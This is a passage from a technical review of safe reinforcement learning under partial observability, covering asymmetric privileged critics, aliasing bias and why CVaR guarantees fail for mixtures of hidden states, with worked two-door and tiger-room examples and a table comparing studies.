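On a second benchmark, the updated Safety-Gymnasium, the cost limit was 2. PIGDreamer's reported costs are inconsistent. One comparison lists costs between 0.93 and 2.01 on five tasks. Another, on four of these tasks, gives an average of 6.0, three times the limit. In the second comparison, memoryless algorithms with a limit of 25 earned less reward. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to the algorithms' inability to use history. The agents also differed in their cost limits, learning methods and access to privileged information, so the comparison can't isolate the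 effect of memory.

PIGDreamer earned a reward of 15.6 in the box-pushing task with a safety cost of 0.4, and it needed only camera images after training. Hogewind and colleagues had blamed the blocked camera for Safe SLAC's failure in a similar task. PIGDreamer's success suggests that the images contained enough information and that the hard part was learning to extract and keep it. However, PIGDreamer also trained for longer and in a newer simulator.

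When Huang and colleagues removed the alignment between the two models' states but kept the privileged critics, the agent did only marginally better than one with no privileged information. Improving what the memory held therefore mattered more than improving the critics. Every version kept its recurrent memory, so the ablation doesn't show what memory itself contributed.

Huang and colleagues also claim to prove that agents without privileged information underestimate risk. Their theorem compares the best value at a belief with the average of the best values in each hidden state. At the junction, with a belief of 0.5 and no cue to consult, the best value at the belief is 2.3. The average is 8.6 because an agent that knew the state would always open the good door. The inequality is correct for reward, but no agent that has to act on the belief can earn 8.6.

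The extension of the result to cost uses the same maximum over actions, as if the agent were trying to incur cost. An agent that had to open a door and wanted to keep its cost low would expect a cost of 0.1 if it knew the state and 0.55 if it didn't, so the inequality is reversed. For any fixed memoryless policy, the two expected costs are equal. The mistake doesn't affect the experiments, because their critics estimate the returns of the policy the agent follows.

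### What a privileged critic needs to see

An asymmetric critic receives the true state during training, while the policy does not. If the policy has a memory, the critic needs more than the true state, because the agent's future also depends on what it remembers. Louette and colleagues describe a critic given only the state as generally ill-defined and a source of biased policy updates.

In the two-door example, the agent takes a penalty of 1 to read the cue on the sign, then returns to the junction with the same door still good. Because the hidden state hasn't changed, a one-step critic that receives only the state gives the junction the same value before and after, so reading the cue always appears to lose 1. If the critic also receives the agent's memory, it can learn that the junction is worth 2.3 to a risk-neutral agent that doesn't know the cue and 8.6 to one that does.

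Louette and colleagues therefore give the critic both the state and the policy's own memory. In their drone pursuit task, this critic learned faster than one that processed the whole history separately. It did only slightly better than a critic with the state alone, and only in the arena with a wall, so the state-only critic's bias seems to have been small in this task. Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, show that the critic doesn't need the full state, since any signal that depends on the state also gives unbiased updates. They propose choosing among signals by testing how much each one improves value prediction. This is close to measuring the variance that the hidden state explains, although they use it to speed up training.

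*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* explains why the extra input helps. It bounds the error of a critic that learns from $m$ actual rewards followed by its own estimate. Without the true state, the bound contains an additional term for aliasing:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{alias}}=\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\Big\|\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^{km}\,\big\|\hat b_{km}-b_{km}\big\|_{\mathrm{TV}}\;\Big|\;z_0\Big]\Big\|.$$

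Here $b_t$ is the belief given the full history at time $t$, $\hat b_t$ is the belief given only the agent's memory, and $z_0$ is the memory at the start. The distance between the beliefs is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, and the outer bars denote a root mean square over starting points. At the two-door junction, a memoryless agent has $\hat b=(0.5,0.5)$ and an agent with the cue has $b=(1,0)$, so the distance is 0.5. A critic that receives both the state and the memory does not have this term.

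The paper's example of the dark treasure and tiger rooms shows how large this bias can be. The treasure room gives a reward of 1 at every step, and an agent that enters a room stays there. With $\gamma=0.9$, a policy that always enters has the following values.

| Observation | True value | One-step estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the treasure room | 9 | 4.5 |
| Outside the tiger room | 0 | 4.5 |
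| In the dark | 5 | 5 |

The bias is 4.5 at each entrance. A critic that sees the state assigns 10 to the treasure room and 0 to the tiger room, so it values both entrances correctly. The agent needs no memory to act well here, because the labels outside show which room to enter, so aliasing harms it only through its effect on learning. The bound is very loose, since the aliasing term is 90 from either entrance, while no value in the example exceeds 10.

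Using the true state also has a drawback. The policy has no access to it, so no adjustment to the policy can match a target that varies with it. If the agent opens each of the two doors half the time, the advantage of opening the left door over its usual behaviour is +6.3 in one state and −6.3 in the other. A memoryless policy can at best fit their average, zero, which leaves a mean squared error of 39.69, again the aliasing spread. The average update is still correct, but the paper notes that the part of its bound for this error may be larger for the asymmetric method.

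### Why the guarantee does not cover tail risk

The proof that an asymmetric critic leaves the average update unchanged relies on the fact that averaging the critic's estimates over hidden states, weighted by each state's probability given the agent's memory, gives the expected return for that memory. This doesn't hold for CVaR, because the CVaR of a mixture can be lower than the weighted average of its components' CVaRs.

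At $\alpha=0.25$, a critic with access to the state assigns the left door a CVaR of 4.4 when it is good and −4 when it is bad, for an average of 0.2. An agent that can't tell the states apart faces a CVaR of −4, so the average understates its risk. With an exit reward of 2, the error is harmless because the agent leaves either way. With no exit reward, the agent would choose the door because 0.2 exceeds 0, even though the worst quarter of outcomes are all losses.

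A published safety limit has the same weakness. *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) limits the average, over starting states, of each state's CVaR. This is less conservative than limiting the CVaR across episodes, because each episode has only one starting state, which makes the return a mixture. The paper argues the opposite on the grounds that CVaR is a convex risk measure, which would be right if the agent received the average of the payments from all starting states. If the good door's position is part of the starting state, the average CVaR is 0.2 for a policy whose CVaR across episodes is −4.

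The critic can still use the true state if it averages the two return distributions before taking the CVaR, or if it learns the expected shortfall below a threshold $\eta$ that is the same in both states. An expected shortfall is a mean, so the proof applies to it for any fixed threshold. The best common threshold at the junction is −4, which gives the correct CVaR of −4. In longer tasks, the agent would also have to track the reward it has already received, and the training algorithm would have to find the threshold. The bounds in the 2025 theory cover only expected returns, so they don't show how accurately such a critic would learn.

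### Which studies bear on the confusion

To show that an agent mistakes aliasing for risk, an experiment would have to vary the agent's memory and risk aversion and measure how much of the spread in outcomes comes from hidden states.

| Study | Memory varied | Risk aversion varied | State-explained variance measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hogewind and colleagues | Yes, full or truncated history on one task | No | No |
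| Zhan and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Doan and colleagues | No, full view of the grid | No | No |
| Huang and colleagues | No, only privileged information | No | No |
| Louette and colleagues | Only in the critic | No | No |
| Zaccaria and colleagues | Yes, window length | No | No |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | Yes, window length | Adapts to predicted risk | No |

None of these experiments directly tests whether agents mistake hidden states for environmental risk. Zaccaria and colleagues' theoretical work comes closest, because it shows how lost history distorts a cost limit and how much extra caution can compensate. Hogewind and colleagues' experimental comparison on PointGoal2 fits the idea that better memory allows more reward at the same level of safety, but the result has other possible explanations. PIGDreamer and the drone study show that the true state can help train an agent with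 memory.
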